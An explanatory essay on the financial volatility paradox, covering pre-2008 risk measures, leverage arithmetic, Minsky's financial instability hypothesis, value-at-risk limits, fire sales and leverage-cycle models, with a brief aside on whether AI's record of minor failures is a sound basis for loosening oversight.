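# The volatility paradox: why measured risk is low before financial crises, and what that suggests about AI's safety record

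## What is the volatility paradox?

The volatility paradox is the claim, in financial economics, that calm markets lead people to borrow and take risks, so that danger builds while measured risk is low. The usual example is the 2008 financial crisis. Shortly before it, most of the common measures of financial risk were low, some at or near record lows.

The VIX is an index that uses option prices to estimate how much investors expect American share prices to swing over the coming month. It fell to 9.89 on January 24, 2007, according to Convextrade's *VIX Index in 2007*, and reached 80.86 on November 20, 2008, its peak for that year, according to Convextrade's *VIX Index in 2008*. Before the crisis, insurance against a large bank's default was also cheap. *The Turner Review*, the post-mortem that Britain's financial regulator published in March 2009, found that the price of this insurance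 had been moderately good at ranking banks by risk. Northern Rock, which soon failed, did look riskier than the others, but prices across the sector implied that risk was historically low.

In Brookings' *When no banks are failing, you've got a silent canary*, Aaron Klein counted 32 months without an American bank failure, from June 2004 to February 2007, the longest such run since 1933. The regulator of national banks looked at the same record in its annual report for 2006 and called the picture "quite positive". Almost 500 banks failed in the five years after the run ended.

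Some people did worry at the time. In April 2007 the International Monetary Fund said volatility was at "remarkably low levels", but in the same report it raised its assessment of market risk because borrowed money could amplify a fall in prices (Kota 2007, *Financial Conditions Strong but Risks Rising*). So the puzzle is partly about how risk is measured and partly about what people do when measured risk is low.

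### The terms

Volatility is how widely prices or returns swing. Analysts usually measure it as the standard deviation of returns over a recent period. If one share alternates between monthly gains and losses of 1%, and another between monthly gains and losses of 10%, both have an average monthly return of zero, but the second is ten times as volatile.

Leverage is assets divided by the owner's capital. A bank that holds $100 of assets, with $5 of its own money and $95 of other people's, has leverage of 20, and a 5% fall in the assets wipes out its capital. At leverage of 40, a 2.5% fall is enough. Martin Gruenberg, then chairman of the FDIC, the agency that insures American bank deposits, said in a January 2025 speech, *Three Financial Crises and Lessons for the Future*, that the five largest American investment banks had leverage of more than 40 by one measure at the end of 2007.

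Value at risk, or VaR, is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a set period. If a bank's one-day VaR at 1% is $10 million, the bank should lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred. VaR doesn't show how large those losses could be. VaR and volatility are both measures of risk that people estimate from recent data. This measured risk can differ from the true risk of a large loss.

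Exogenous risk comes from shocks outside the financial system, such as a fall in productivity. Endogenous risk comes from participants reacting to losses and to each other. The standard example is a forced sale, in which a fund sells to meet a debt or a risk limit, the sale pushes the price down, and the lower price forces another fund to sell.

*Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) explains the distinction between exogenous and endogenous risk with the Millennium Bridge in London, which began to sway violently on its opening day in June 2000. Its engineers had apparently assumed that thousands of people walking at random would never fall into step. But when a bridge moves underfoot, everyone on it adjusts their stance at the same moment, which pushes the bridge further and makes everyone adjust again. A gust of wind, which is exogenous, could start the sway, and the walkers' endogenous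 response then kept it going. In later tests, the engineers found that the movement grew only slightly until there were 156 people on the bridge, and then grew sharply when ten more were added. They would therefore have learned very little about how the bridge would move under 170 people from years of uneventful crossings by groups of 150.

Danielsson and Shin criticize financial risk management for treating the market as a roulette wheel, whose past spins are a fair guide to future ones, when the market is closer to poker. They add that the roulette view does little harm in ordinary conditions but fails in a crisis, which is what risk management is for.

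### The arithmetic

Expected loss is the chance of a failure multiplied by the exposure, which is how much people would lose if the failure occurred. In finance, the main form of exposure is leverage. If a failure has a 2% chance of happening in a given year and would cost $100 million, the expected loss is $2 million a year. If the chance then halves, the new expected loss depends on how much exposure people take on in response.

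| | Chance | Exposure | Expected loss | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2% | $100m | $2.0m | |
| Exposure unchanged | 1% | $100m | $1.0m | 0% |
| Exposure grows by half | 1% | $150m | $1.5m | 50% |
| Exposure doubles | 1% | $200m | $2.0m | 100% |
| Exposure triples | 1% | $300m | $3.0m | 200% |

The offset is the share of the fall in risk that people cancel by increasing their exposure. If the chance of a loss halves and exposure stays the same, expected loss also halves. If exposure instead grows by half, expected loss falls by only a quarter, so the offset is partial. If exposure doubles, the offset is full and expected loss is unchanged. If exposure triples, expected loss rises by half. In general, when the chance of a loss falls to a fraction *a* of its old value, exposure has to grow by a factor of 1/*a* to cancel the whole gain in safety.

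A simple rule of thumb makes higher leverage fully offset a fall in volatility. Bookstaber (2011), in *The Volatility Paradox*, describes investors who see volatility fall by a third and feel entitled to multiply their leverage by 1.5. Two thirds times one and a half is one, so their capital swings as much as before. Formal risk limits can have the same effect. In *Chaos and Synchronization in Financial Leverages Dynamics* (2026), banks estimate volatility, σ, and set their target leverage at the most the limit allows, 1/(ασ), where α is a constant that depends on how rare a breach of the limit has to be. Target leverage times estimated volatility therefore always equals 1/α.

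The same rule leads investors to sell when volatility rises. Bookstaber (2017), in *Our Low Risk (Low Volatility) World*, gives the example of a fund that aims to keep its volatility at 12%. When the market's volatility is 12%, the fund can invest everything it has. If that rises to 24%, the fund sells half of its holdings into a market that is already unsettled.

The table doesn't show that higher leverage can exactly offset lower volatility for ordinary price swings and still more than offset it in a crash. If a bank moves from leverage of 10 to leverage of 20 because volatility has halved, its capital is no more at risk in a typical month than before. But a 6% fall in asset prices, which would once have wiped out 60% of its capital, now wipes out all of it. Whether the bank is less safe depends on whether large falls have become rarer along with small ones, and we can't tell that from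 a standard deviation taken from a few quiet years.

### Three claims under one name

In its weakest sense, the volatility paradox means that calm does not put an end to crises. *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector*, by Brunnermeier and Sannikov, introduced the term for a system that is "prone to crises even if exogenous risk is low". The severe crisis of 2008 followed a long calm, and one such case is enough to refute anyone who thought crises were over. This claim is compatible with calm making the system safer, since crises could become half as frequent without disappearing.

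A stronger claim is that calm leads people to take more risk, which cancels part of the gain (the partial offset in the table). Evidence for this has to show that people increased their exposure *because* measured risk had fallen, and roughly by how much. Rising leverage during a quiet decade isn't enough evidence, since leverage can rise for other reasons. Gruenberg's FDIC speech mentions several from before 2008, including a long period of low interest rates and rules that let banks hold little capital against risky mortgages.

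The strongest claim is that calm makes crises more likely or worse overall, so that the offset exceeds 100%. *The Volatility Paradox* (2017), from the Office of Financial Research, the American government body that monitors financial stability, comes close to this. It raises the possibility that low volatility changes investors' behaviour in ways that leave the system more fragile. Brunnermeier and Sannikov use similar language in the abstract of their 2012 working paper, *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector*, where low exogenous risk leads to higher leverage and so to a system "more prone to systemic volatility spikes". Even that is narrower than it sounds, because sharper spikes concern severity, and crises could become more severe but rarer.

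Supporting the strongest claim requires comparing many periods, including calm ones that were not followed by trouble. In the best-known attempt, *Low risk as a predictor of financial crises*, Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018) use data from 60 countries, going back to 1800 for some. They report that the level of volatility does not predict crises, but volatility below its trend does.

These claims are easy to confuse, but the 2008 crisis doesn't support them equally. It proves the mildest claim and suggests that the partial offset is real. It is only a single observation in support of the strongest claim, that stability is dangerous, and proving that would take much more evidence.

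### Wrong readings, and readings that change behaviour

Measured risk can be low before a disaster simply because the measurement is wrong. Haldane (2009), then the Bank of England's director for financial stability, makes this case about banks' pre-2008 models in the speech *Why banks failed the stress test*. The banks had fitted many of these models to data from October 1998 to June 2007, a period Haldane calls the "Golden Decade". Over the long run, the standard deviation of British economic growth has been four times what it was in those years, and that of inflation seven times. Haldane calculated the VaR of a group of British banks from their share prices up to July 2007. Adding the crisis data then available raised it by almost 60% on average. On this account, the danger already existed, but the sample was too short and too calm to include it. Some of the danger was visible in other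 ways. Jeffrey Frankel, writing for Harvard's Belfer Center in 2017, pointed out that in 2006 anyone could have listed a fall in house prices as a possible source of crisis, since they were at record highs and far out of line with rents.

An accurate low reading of risk can also lead to trouble. Suppose that the economy really has become steadier. Lenders correctly notice the improvement and respond by lending more against less capital. The system then has thinner cushions than it had when they measured the risk, so a shock that it would once have absorbed can set off forced sales. In Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model, too, agents know that shocks will come and choose their leverage accordingly.

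The outcome is much worse when the measured fall in risk isn't real. Suppose, in the table's example, that the measured chance of failure falls from 2% to 1% while the true chance stays at 2%. People increase their exposure by half, to $150 million, and believe that their expected loss has dropped from $2 million to $1.5 million, when it has risen to $3 million. A moderate increase in exposure would still leave everyone safer if the risk had really fallen, but here there is no gain to offset it, so any increase makes matters worse. The strongest claim then holds even if nobody overreacts.

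A bank can improve a wrong risk estimate by using longer runs of data and harsher stress tests, which ask how it would fare in a specified disaster. *The Turner Review* noted that banks often estimated VaR from as little as 12 months of prices, and recommended much longer periods. Better measurement helps less when the estimate is already correct. If lenders respond to real safety by borrowing more, a more precise estimate of that safety may just let them borrow with more confidence.

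Real episodes tend to mix the two. Bookstaber argues that high leverage can produce unusually low volatility. When many investors have borrowed heavily and stand ready to buy anything that dips, a small price move is enough to attract a buyer, and bad news hardly affects prices. The low volatility then encourages more leverage. In that loop, measured volatility accurately describes how prices have been moving, and probably how they will move next month, but it is a very poor guide to what happens if the buyers run out of money. Markets can also be quiet when traders lack confidence. Volatility in the market for interest-rate swaps was very low in the summer of 1998, just before Russia's default, and Bookstaber, who was working in finance at the time, attributes this to traders who found things so uncertain that they stayed away.

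The same question arises about AI. If AI systems have so far produced mostly minor failures, people may take that record as a reason to give them larger tasks, with more at stake and fewer checks. The record might be a poor sample of what can go wrong, or it might accurately describe systems that people were still using cautiously.

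## Why did Minsky think that stability breeds instability?

The idea behind the volatility paradox is decades older than the name and comes mainly from Hyman Minsky (1919–1996), an American economist. Minsky grew up during the Great Depression and spent much of his career asking whether such a collapse could happen again. He concluded that capitalist economies produce their own financial crises, and that long periods of prosperity make these crises more likely. He called this the financial instability hypothesis.

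In *Stabilizing an Unstable Economy*, Minsky (1986) blamed instability on the economy's "internal processes", not on external shocks or ignorant policymakers (quoted in the blog post *Hyman Minsky on speculative finance*, 2009). He therefore saw the risk as endogenous. His most compact statement of the argument is *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (Minsky, 1992), which is about eight pages long and starts from how borrowers expect to pay their debts.

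### Hedge, speculative and Ponzi finance

A hedge borrower (the term is unrelated to hedge funds) can pay both interest and principal out of income. A speculative borrower can pay the interest but not the principal, so they need a new loan whenever an old one falls due. A Ponzi borrower can't even cover the interest, and has to borrow more or sell something to pay it.

Ponzi finance is named after Charles Ponzi, who paid returns to his Boston depositors out of new deposits, but it doesn't have to be fraudulent. In *Can "It" Happen Again?*, Minsky (1982) pointed out that any slow investment project with uncertain returns has an element of Ponzi finance. The Levy Economics Institute's *Did Hyman Minsky Find the Secret Behind Financial Crashes?* compares the three types of finance to mortgages. An ordinary repayment mortgage is hedge finance, and an interest-only mortgage is closer to speculative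 finance. Ponzi finance is like paying nothing for several years and hoping that the house will sell for enough to cover the loan and all the missed payments.

Suppose that a building earns its owner 80 a year.

| Loan | Interest rate | Yearly payment | Left from 80 | Kind of finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400, repaid over ten years | 6% | 54 | 26 | Hedge |
| 900, interest only | 6% | 54 | 26 | Speculative |
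| 900, interest only | 9% | 81 | −1 | Ponzi |
| 400, repaid over ten years | 9% | 62 | 18 | Hedge |

At 6%, the owner who borrowed 400 and the owner who borrowed 900 pay the same amount each year and have the same amount left over. Anyone who checked only whether they paid on time would think they were equally safe. But after ten years the first owner owes nothing, while the second still owes 900 and has to find someone willing to lend it. If the rate has risen to 9% by then, the new loan costs more than the building earns. The second owner has then become a Ponzi borrower, despite doing nothing differently and having tenants who always paid their rent. The first owner would still have been a hedge borrower if the rate had been 9% from the start.

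The higher rate also makes the building less valuable. If buyers treat it as a permanent income of 80 a year and discount that income at the going interest rate, it is worth 1,333 at 6% but only 889 at 9%. The shortfall of 1 a year would add little to the debt, which would reach only about 915 after ten years if a lender kept covering it at 9%. But a lender has little reason to renew a loan of 900 against a building worth 889. Minsky thought that a reversal of this kind, together with disappointing income, explained the difficulties of American airlines, property trusts and New York City in 1974–75.

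Banks are speculative borrowers almost by definition, since their depositors can withdraw money long before the banks' own borrowers repay. In its passage on speculative finance, Minsky's 1992 paper lists banks as "hedge units", along with governments and companies that rely on short-term debt. This is almost certainly a slip for "speculative units", because all of them have to keep renewing their debts, and Minsky had written in 1978 that "Banks are speculative finance units".

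### From good years to thin margins

Minsky called his two conclusions theorems, although the 1992 paper proves neither. The first is that an economy is stable under some financing regimes and unstable under others. The second is that prolonged prosperity moves an economy from a stable regime to an unstable one.

The claim about regimes follows fairly naturally from the building example. Hedge borrowers depend on their customers and costs, while speculative borrowers also depend on lenders to refinance each loan that falls due. A rise in interest rates causes minor problems if most debt is hedge debt, but if much of it is speculative or Ponzi, the same rise leaves many borrowers short of cash at once and can set off forced sales.

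Minsky made his clearest argument for the claim about prosperity in a 1977 essay. He started with an economy that is doing well, but where people still remember a recent slump. Borrowers and lenders therefore leave a margin of safety, so that income would cover the payments even in a bad year. Wray and Tymoigne (2008), in *Macroeconomics Meets Hyman P. Minsky*, give the example of a buyer who expects an asset to yield returns worth $1 million today but won't pay more than $750,000 for it, which leaves a $250,000 margin of safety.

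The good years continue, and nearly everyone repays. The people who borrowed most have done best. As Minsky put it, "it paid to lever". In hindsight, the old cushions seem larger than they needed to be. The bank that would once have lent 400 against the building becomes willing to lend 500, and eventually 900. Buyers who borrow more can bid more, so prices rise and builders put up more buildings.

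Tymoigne (2006), in *The Minskyan System, Part I*, argues that this story doesn't need people to be euphoric or irrational, although critics have often assumed that it does. Nobody knows the true odds of a slump, so loan officers rely on shared conventions about what is safe, and they revise these based on how their existing loans are doing. Euphoria may develop, but only late and briefly. Competition also discourages caution. Tymoigne quotes the economist Albert Wojnilower, whose bank clients in the 1960s used to ask how far they could prudently depart from traditional standards. He always told them to stay with the majority, because moving first might provoke the regulators and lagging would lose them business.

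The loan officers' records may be accurate, but they describe borrowers with wide margins, so they are weak evidence about how the owner who borrowed 900 would cope in a bad year.

Rising profits make the heavier debts look sound. Minsky drew on a result from the Polish economist Michał Kalecki. In a simple economy with no government or foreign trade, where workers spend all their wages and owners save all their profits, total profits equal total investment. Suppose that firms making consumer goods pay wages of 100, firms making machines pay wages of 30, and the machines sell for 40. Workers spend all 130 on consumer goods, which gives the consumer-goods firms a profit of 30. The machine makers earn 10, so total profits are 40, the same amount that firms spent on machines. So when firms borrow to invest more, firms as a group earn more and can pay their debts easily. If investment later halves,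 profits halve too, but firms still owe what they borrowed.

Bankers speed up the process. Minsky called them "merchants of debt", who look for new things to lend against and new ways to raise money to make a profit. His examples from the 1970s include property trusts and tradable certificates of deposit. Each new instrument let someone borrow more, which pushed asset prices up again.

In Minsky's account, the boom ends when interest rates rise. They may rise because builders with half-finished projects will borrow at almost any rate to complete them, or because the central bank wants to stop inflation. Speculative borrowers become Ponzi borrowers, existing Ponzi borrowers lose their remaining capital, and forced sales of assets begin. Investment falls, which lowers profits, so even some hedge borrowers can no longer pay their debts. When the central bank raises rates, it is responding to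 inflation that the boom helped to cause, so its decision is not purely an external shock. The same decision would do much less damage in an economy of hedge borrowers.

### Why rescues can add to the danger

When Minsky published his collected essays in 1982, America had gone more than 35 years without a depression, and he also had to explain why. He called this a "striking success" and credited much of it to the size of the government. *Minsky's Analysis of Financial Capitalism* (Papadimitriou and Wray, 1999) puts federal spending at about 3% of national output before the Second World War and 20–25% after it. In a recession, a large government collects less tax and pays out more in benefits, and its deficit adds to profits. If investment in the example above falls from 40 to 20, a deficit of 20 keeps total profits at 40. American unemployment reached 8.9% in May 1975, but disposable income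 didn't fall in any quarter from 1973 to 1975.

Central banks help by lending to institutions that would otherwise fail and bring down their creditors. But a rescue also protects people from the results of their own risk-taking, so they have less reason to be careful next time. Papadimitriou and Wray cite the rescue that the Federal Reserve arranged in 1998 for the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. They report that the United States had no financial crises between the Second World War and 1966, and that crises then became more frequent and more severe, though none led to a depression.

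This history fits a partial offset better than it fits Minsky's remark that stability "is destabilizing." Government support made depressions rarer, and borrowers used up some of that safety by taking on more debt. Minsky did worry that each rescue would have to be larger than the last, and that the support would eventually fail or cause runaway inflation. But his argument compares an economy late in a calm period with the same economy at the start of that period, rather than with one that had stayed turbulent.

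### Objections

Minsky stated his theory almost entirely in words, and economists complained for decades that they couldn't tell exactly what it claimed. One critic in 1967 called it full of "empty boxes". *Minsky models*, a sympathetic survey by Nikolaidi and Stockhammer (2017), agrees that his writings "lack analytical clarity". It sorts the attempts to formalize his ideas into eight families and finds no agreed version.

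Some of these models do make his claims precise. In one that Charles published in 2008, banks charge firms a higher interest rate the more debt the firms have relative to their capital, so interest payments grow faster than debt. Suppose the rate is 2% plus a tenth of the ratio of debt to capital. A firm with debt at 20% of its capital pays a rate of 4%, which comes to 0.8% of its capital a year. If its debt doubles to 40%, the rate rises to 6% and its interest payments triple to 2.4% of its capital. Interest payments reduce profits and discourage investment. The model has one equilibrium with low debt and high investment, to which the economy returns after a small disturbance, and another with high debt and low investment, which is unstable.

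That captures Minsky's distinction between stable and unstable regimes, but it doesn't explain why prosperity would move an economy from one to the other. Another family of models does, by having firms aim for more debt after a period of calm or rapid growth and less after a volatile one. This can produce cycles and instability. However, the modellers assume the very behaviour that Minsky's critics might doubt, so the models show that his story is coherent and leave open whether it is true. (Later models of risk limits get similar behaviour from the way that banks measure risk.)

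Lavoie and Seccareccia raise a more damaging objection in *Minsky's Financial Fragility Hypothesis*, where they call his theoretical analysis "rather faulty". They accuse him of assuming that what is true of one firm is true of all firms together. A firm that borrows to invest becomes more indebted, but its spending is also income for the firm that makes the equipment, as *The Missing Macro Link* summarizes the criticism. If Minsky was right that investment creates profits, leverage across all firms needn't rise in a boom.

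Suppose that firms as a group have assets of 1,000 and debts of 500, so their leverage is 2, and an airline borrows 100 to buy a plane. Kalecki's result implies that this investment generates profits of 100 across the firms. If they keep all of it and pay off debt, they have assets of 1,100, debts of 500 and leverage of about 1.8. If they pay it all out to shareholders, who save it, debts rise to 600 and leverage to 2.2. If they keep half, leverage stays at 2. So a boom financed by debt can raise, lower or preserve leverage, depending on what firms do with their profits. Lavoie and Seccareccia also looked at data from Canada and other rich countries, and judged the empirical basis of the hypothesis shaky.

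The reply in *The problem of increasing fragility in the "financial instability hypothesis"* concedes that Minsky's argument doesn't hold in general, but points out that leverage is only one part of fragility. If the building's owner replaces the ten-year loan of 400 with one that falls due every year, leverage is unchanged, but the owner now depends on lenders' willingness to renew the loan. Debt can also grow before the new investment raises profits. And the profits may go to firms other than the ones that borrowed, so the plane maker's good year doesn't help the airline pay its lender.

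Some models in Nikolaidi and Stockhammer's survey avoid the problem by having households take on the debt. In one group, poorer households borrow to keep up with the spending of richer ones until banks decide that the interest has become too heavy for the borrowers. In another, mortgages push up house prices, and higher prices support larger mortgages. Both are plausible, especially after the 2008 crisis, but they change Minsky's theory, which focused on business investment and didn't make house prices central. Lavoie and Seccareccia seem to be right that rising leverage isn't inevitable, but the replies are right that an economy can become more fragile even without it.

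The hypothesis also doesn't predict when stability will turn into instability. Minsky wrote that experiments with heavier debt "can go on for years", while the change of mind that ends them can be "quite sudden". This makes the theory hard to refute, since a supporter can always say that a continuing calm hasn't lasted long enough. Formal models specify conditions instead of dates, such as a level of debt beyond which the economy no longer recovers by itself, but they differ on what ends a boom. In some, banks raise interest rates as debts mount, and in others, inflation pushes rates up.

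Minsky suggested examining cash flows throughout the economy to find out how much debt depends on refinancing and how close borrowers are to being unable to pay. This makes his hypothesis testable. If he was right, the share of speculative and Ponzi finance should rise during a calm, and the calm should be the cause. Even economists close to Minsky disagree about whether this happened before 2008. Kregel, a scholar at the Levy Institute, where Minsky spent his last years, found thin safety margins and Ponzi finance in the American subprime mortgage crisis, but argued that the internal process Minsky described had not produced them.

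## How do risk limits turn a calm market into an indebted one?

Minsky's lenders lowered their standards gradually, as good years changed their view of what was safe. A value-at-risk limit lets a bank borrow more as soon as its volatility estimate falls, even if nobody at the bank has become more optimistic or less careful.

### The leverage rule

Suppose a bank has assets *A* and capital *E*, and the monthly returns on its assets follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Normal returns fall more than 2.33 standard deviations below their average 1% of the time, so the bank's one-month VaR at 1% is 2.33σ*A*. If VaR may not exceed capital, then 2.33σ*A* ≤ *E*, so leverage, *A*/*E*, can be at most 1/(2.33σ). The constant α in the rule 1/(ασ) is therefore 2.33 for a 1% limit.

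| Estimated volatility | True volatility | Leverage | Fall that wipes out capital | Chance of ruin in a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 10.7 | 9.3% | 1% |
| 2% | 2% | 21.5 | 4.7% | 1% |
| 2% | 4% | 21.5 | 4.7% | 12% |

If volatility has really halved, the bank's extra leverage exactly offsets the fall, and its chance of ruin stays at 1 in 100. If the bank had kept its leverage at 10.7, that chance would have dropped to about 1 in 600,000.

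The last row shows what happens if volatility returns to 4% before the bank has reduced its leverage. A 4.7% fall, which used to happen in one month out of a hundred, now happens in about one month out of eight. The bank's 2% estimate may have been accurate when the bank made it.

The figure of 2.33 relies on normal returns, and real markets have more large losses than a normal distribution implies. *Chaos and Synchronization in Financial Leverages Dynamics* derives a limit without that assumption, using Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds how often any variable with a given standard deviation falls far from its average. For a 1% limit, this gives α = 10, so the bank's leverage can be only 2.5 when volatility is 4%, and 5 when it is 2%. This limit is far more cautious, but the bank still doubles its leverage when its volatility estimate halves. It would also do so under the international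 capital rules of 1996, which required banks to hold three times their ten-day VaR against trading losses.

Lenders could impose a similar rule even if there were no regulators. Adrian and Shin (2014), in *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk*, modelled a bank that can buy either good securities or bad ones, which have a lower average return but a bigger possible gain. If the bank has little of its own money at stake, it is tempted to gamble on the bad ones, because its lenders would bear most of the loss. The lenders therefore cap its borrowing. Under fairly general assumptions about extreme losses, the cap that removes the temptation also keeps the bank's chance of failure constant, so the bank can borrow more in good times and must borrow less in bad ones. Economists call this pattern procyclical leverage.

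### Forced sales

So far, the bank's trades haven't affected prices. When they do, high leverage is dangerous even if the bank's estimate of volatility was right.

Adrian and Shin (2008), in *Liquidity and Leverage*, give the example of a bank with securities worth 100, debt of 90 and capital of 10. If prices rise by 1%, its capital grows to 11 and its leverage drops to 9.2. To get back to leverage of 10, it borrows another 9 and buys more securities, bringing its assets to 110. If those assets then fall to 109, its capital is 10 again and it has to sell 9. So the bank buys after prices rise and sells after they fall.

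A 1% fall in prices costs a bank with leverage *L* *L*% of its capital. To restore its leverage, it has to shrink its assets by *L*% too. The fall in prices has already removed 1%, so it has to sell the remaining *L* − 1%. That is 9% of its original assets at leverage of 10, and 19% at leverage of 20.

A bank with capital of 5 and leverage of 10 has assets of 50, and has to sell 4.5 after a 1% fall in prices. At leverage of 20, it has assets of 100 and has to sell 19, which is more than four times as much. If the bank doubled its leverage because volatility had halved, a typical fall in prices would be half as large but would still force it to sell about twice as much as before. The higher leverage exactly offsets the effect of lower volatility on the bank's own chance of ruin, but more than offsets its effect on the sales that the bank imposes on everyone else.

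Those sales matter if they push prices down. Suppose each sale worth 1 lowers prices by 0.03%. After an initial fall of 1%, the bank with assets of 50 sells 4.5, which lowers prices a little more, so it sells a little more, and so on. Prices fall by about 1.15% in total, and the bank loses 11% of its capital. For the bank with assets of 100, the same initial fall grows to about 2%, and the bank loses 35% of its capital and sells a third of its assets.

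*Fire-Sale Spillovers and Systemic Risk* (Duarte and Eisenbach, 2013) estimated these losses for American broker-dealers, a group that included the Wall Street investment banks. Broker-dealers borrow heavily through repos, which are short-term loans secured on securities. If all assets financed by repos fell in price by 1%, the resulting forced sales would cost the broker-dealers another 8% of their capital on average, and over 12% during the financial crisis.

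Falling prices also raise measured volatility, which tightens the limit. The same increase in volatility forces larger sales when measured volatility starts low. If a bank's estimate rises from 4% to 4.5%, its permitted leverage drops from 10.7 to 9.5, and it has to sell 11% of its assets. If the estimate rises from 2% to 2.5%, permitted leverage drops from 21.5 to 17.2, and the bank has to sell 20%. These sales come on top of any it makes because it has lost capital.

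### Do banks behave this way?

Adrian and Shin compared how different borrowers' leverage moved with the size of their assets between 1963 and 2006. Households mostly did nothing when house prices rose, so their leverage fell as their assets grew. Commercial banks seemed to aim for constant leverage. Broker-dealers' leverage rose and fell with their assets, so these firms were doing more than returning to a fixed leverage target.

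In a 2014 paper, Adrian and Shin tested whether measured risk explained this. They divided reported VaR by assets for each of eight large American banks, including the five main investment banks of the time. During the crisis, VaR per dollar of assets rose by more than five of its pre-2007 standard deviations. Between the second and fourth quarters of 2008, the banks' average leverage fell by more than five standard deviations, while the ratio of VaR to capital hardly changed. We would expect this pattern if the banks were cutting their assets until their VaR fitted their capital again.

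The banks' risk estimates also lagged the market. The volatility implied by options on their shares peaked in December 2008, but their reported VaR per dollar of assets didn't peak until June 2009, because the banks calculated VaR from past data. A bank that followed its VaR closely would have been under pressure to sell for months after implied volatility had started to fall.

If banks followed the rule exactly, leverage would double whenever VaR per dollar of assets halved. Adrian and Shin found that at the five investment banks, leverage was only about 30–40% higher when VaR per dollar halved. VaR as a share of capital would then fall by roughly a third instead of staying the same, so the higher leverage would offset 30–40% of the fall in VaR per dollar. I'd treat this as a rough estimate because it is based on a correlation. In 2008, for example, frightened lenders would probably have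 forced banks to shrink whatever their risk models showed.

The evidence is also much better for the bust than for the boom. During the crisis, leverage moved almost one for one with measured risk. But from 2001 to early 2007 the banks' risk measures stayed within a narrow band, which makes it hard to tell how banks respond when risk falls. The 2008 paper reports that leverage was fairly constant before 2007 at all the investment banks except Goldman Sachs, where it rose markedly. In 2007, both leverage and the ratio of VaR to capital increased at most of these banks, so they took more risk than a constant VaR limit would have allowed.

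There is some evidence that the banks' borrowing affects markets. Adrian and Shin found that weekly growth in dealers' repos helped predict the next week's change in the VIX, raising the share of the variation they could explain from about 5% to 9%. Repo growth predicted the extra amount that investors pay for protection against volatility, but not how much share prices moved. This fits the idea that growing balance sheets increase the appetite for risk, but it isn't direct evidence of forced sales.

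### Calm that the borrowers create

In the leverage rule, banks respond to volatility. If they are large enough, they also affect it, like Bookstaber's investors who buy every dip.

*Procyclical Leverage and Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2012) models a market with banks, which borrow as much as a value-at-risk (VaR) limit allows, and value investors such as pension funds, which buy more as prices fall. The banks correctly anticipate how volatile prices will be, including the effect of their own trades, rather than extrapolating from the past.

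When the banks have plenty of capital, prices move less than they would in a market with no banks. That low volatility lets the banks use high leverage. If the banks lose capital, the limit forces them to sell after each loss, and volatility rises. In the three economists' formula, volatility peaks at nearly one and a half times its level in a market without banks. If the banks have almost no capital left, volatility falls back towards that level, because they are too small to affect prices.

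Another version of the model has several assets that face independent outside shocks. When the banks are short of capital, they respond to a loss on one asset by selling all of them, so the prices start to fall together and diversification protects the banks less. Danielsson and colleagues assume the VaR limit instead of deriving it, and their banks care only about immediate returns, but their results don't require anyone to misjudge risk.

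*Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility* (Thurner, Farmer and Geanakoplos, 2009) reports a similar pattern in a computer simulation. Ten funds buy an asset whenever its price is below fair value, while other traders buy and sell almost at random. The funds can borrow up to a maximum leverage set by their lender. When they can't borrow at all, returns are close to a normal distribution. When the maximum leverage is 10, both small price changes and very large falls become more common.

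Under a normal distribution, a fall of four standard deviations is about 700 times rarer than a fall of two. In the simulation with maximum leverage of 10, a large fall was only about six times rarer than a fall half its size. Someone who estimated the chance of a crash from the many quiet periods would therefore badly underestimate it.

The funds cause both the calm and the crashes. When they are below their maximum leverage, they buy as the price drops, which steadies it. At the maximum, a further drop forces them to sell, even though the asset is now a better bargain. In the crashes that Thurner and colleagues examined, the random traders hadn't done anything unusual just before, and shocks of the same size had been harmless when the funds had less debt.

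Competition pushed the funds towards this point. When nine funds were limited to leverage of 3 and the tenth could go higher, the tenth earned better returns and attracted more money from investors. This is a mechanical version of Minsky's remark that "it paid to lever".

The three researchers then tried a leverage limit that tightened when recent volatility rose. It was never higher than the fixed limit it replaced, but when the fixed limit was between 7 and 15, more funds defaulted under the new one. A lender can protect itself by tightening the limit for one fund, but when lenders tighten it for every fund at once, they cause a wave of sales.

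This result depends on how the funds respond to losses. Thurner and colleagues point out that the feedback would disappear if funds never sold into a falling market and failed funds handed their assets to a bank that kept them. The simulation also compares one lending rule with another, so it doesn't show that a calm period leads to more defaults than a turbulent one.

### A cycle without outside shocks

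*The dynamics of the leverage cycle* (Aymanns and Farmer, 2014) showed that a VaR limit can produce repeated booms and crashes when banks estimate risk from past prices. *Taming the Basel Leverage Cycle* (Aymanns, Caccioli and colleagues, 2015) simplified the market to one bank and one fund. The bank estimates volatility from past returns with a memory of about two years, giving recent returns more weight. It then borrows or sells to reach the leverage that its VaR limit allows. The fund doesn't borrow. It gradually buys when the price is below fair value and sells when it is above.

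The price settles at its fair value if the bank is tiny, but if the bank is large enough to affect the market, price and leverage rise slowly for years and then collapse. This cycle repeats about every 15 years even without outside shocks, and about every 10 years when the researchers add random ones.

The boom is slow because the bank's memory of the last crash takes time to fade. If true volatility suddenly dropped from 4% to 2% and stayed there, the bank's estimate, with the memory used in this model, would still be about 2.9% after two years and 2.4% after four. Under the 1% limit in the first table, its permitted leverage would rise from 10.7 to 14.9 and then to 18.2. The bank would keep buying throughout those years, although the market had become no safer since the initial drop.

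In the model, the bank's purchases make the price climb smoothly, which lowers measured volatility further and lets the bank borrow more. By the end of the boom, its leverage is so high that a tiny rise in estimated volatility forces it to make large sales. The sales push the price down and raise the estimate again. The crash ends when the asset is cheap enough for the fund to buy heavily. Volatility is then high, leverage is low, and the cycle starts over.

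The model's close resemblance to the Great Moderation and the crisis that followed is weaker evidence than it seems, because Aymanns and colleagues chose the bank's size and riskiness partly so that the cycle would last about ten years and the price would roughly halve in the crash. With those choices, the bank's leverage is only about 6, compared with around 20 for real banks. They describe the match with history as "suggestive" and say the crisis had many other possible causes. The model does show that a boom and crash of this shape *can* come from risk management alone.

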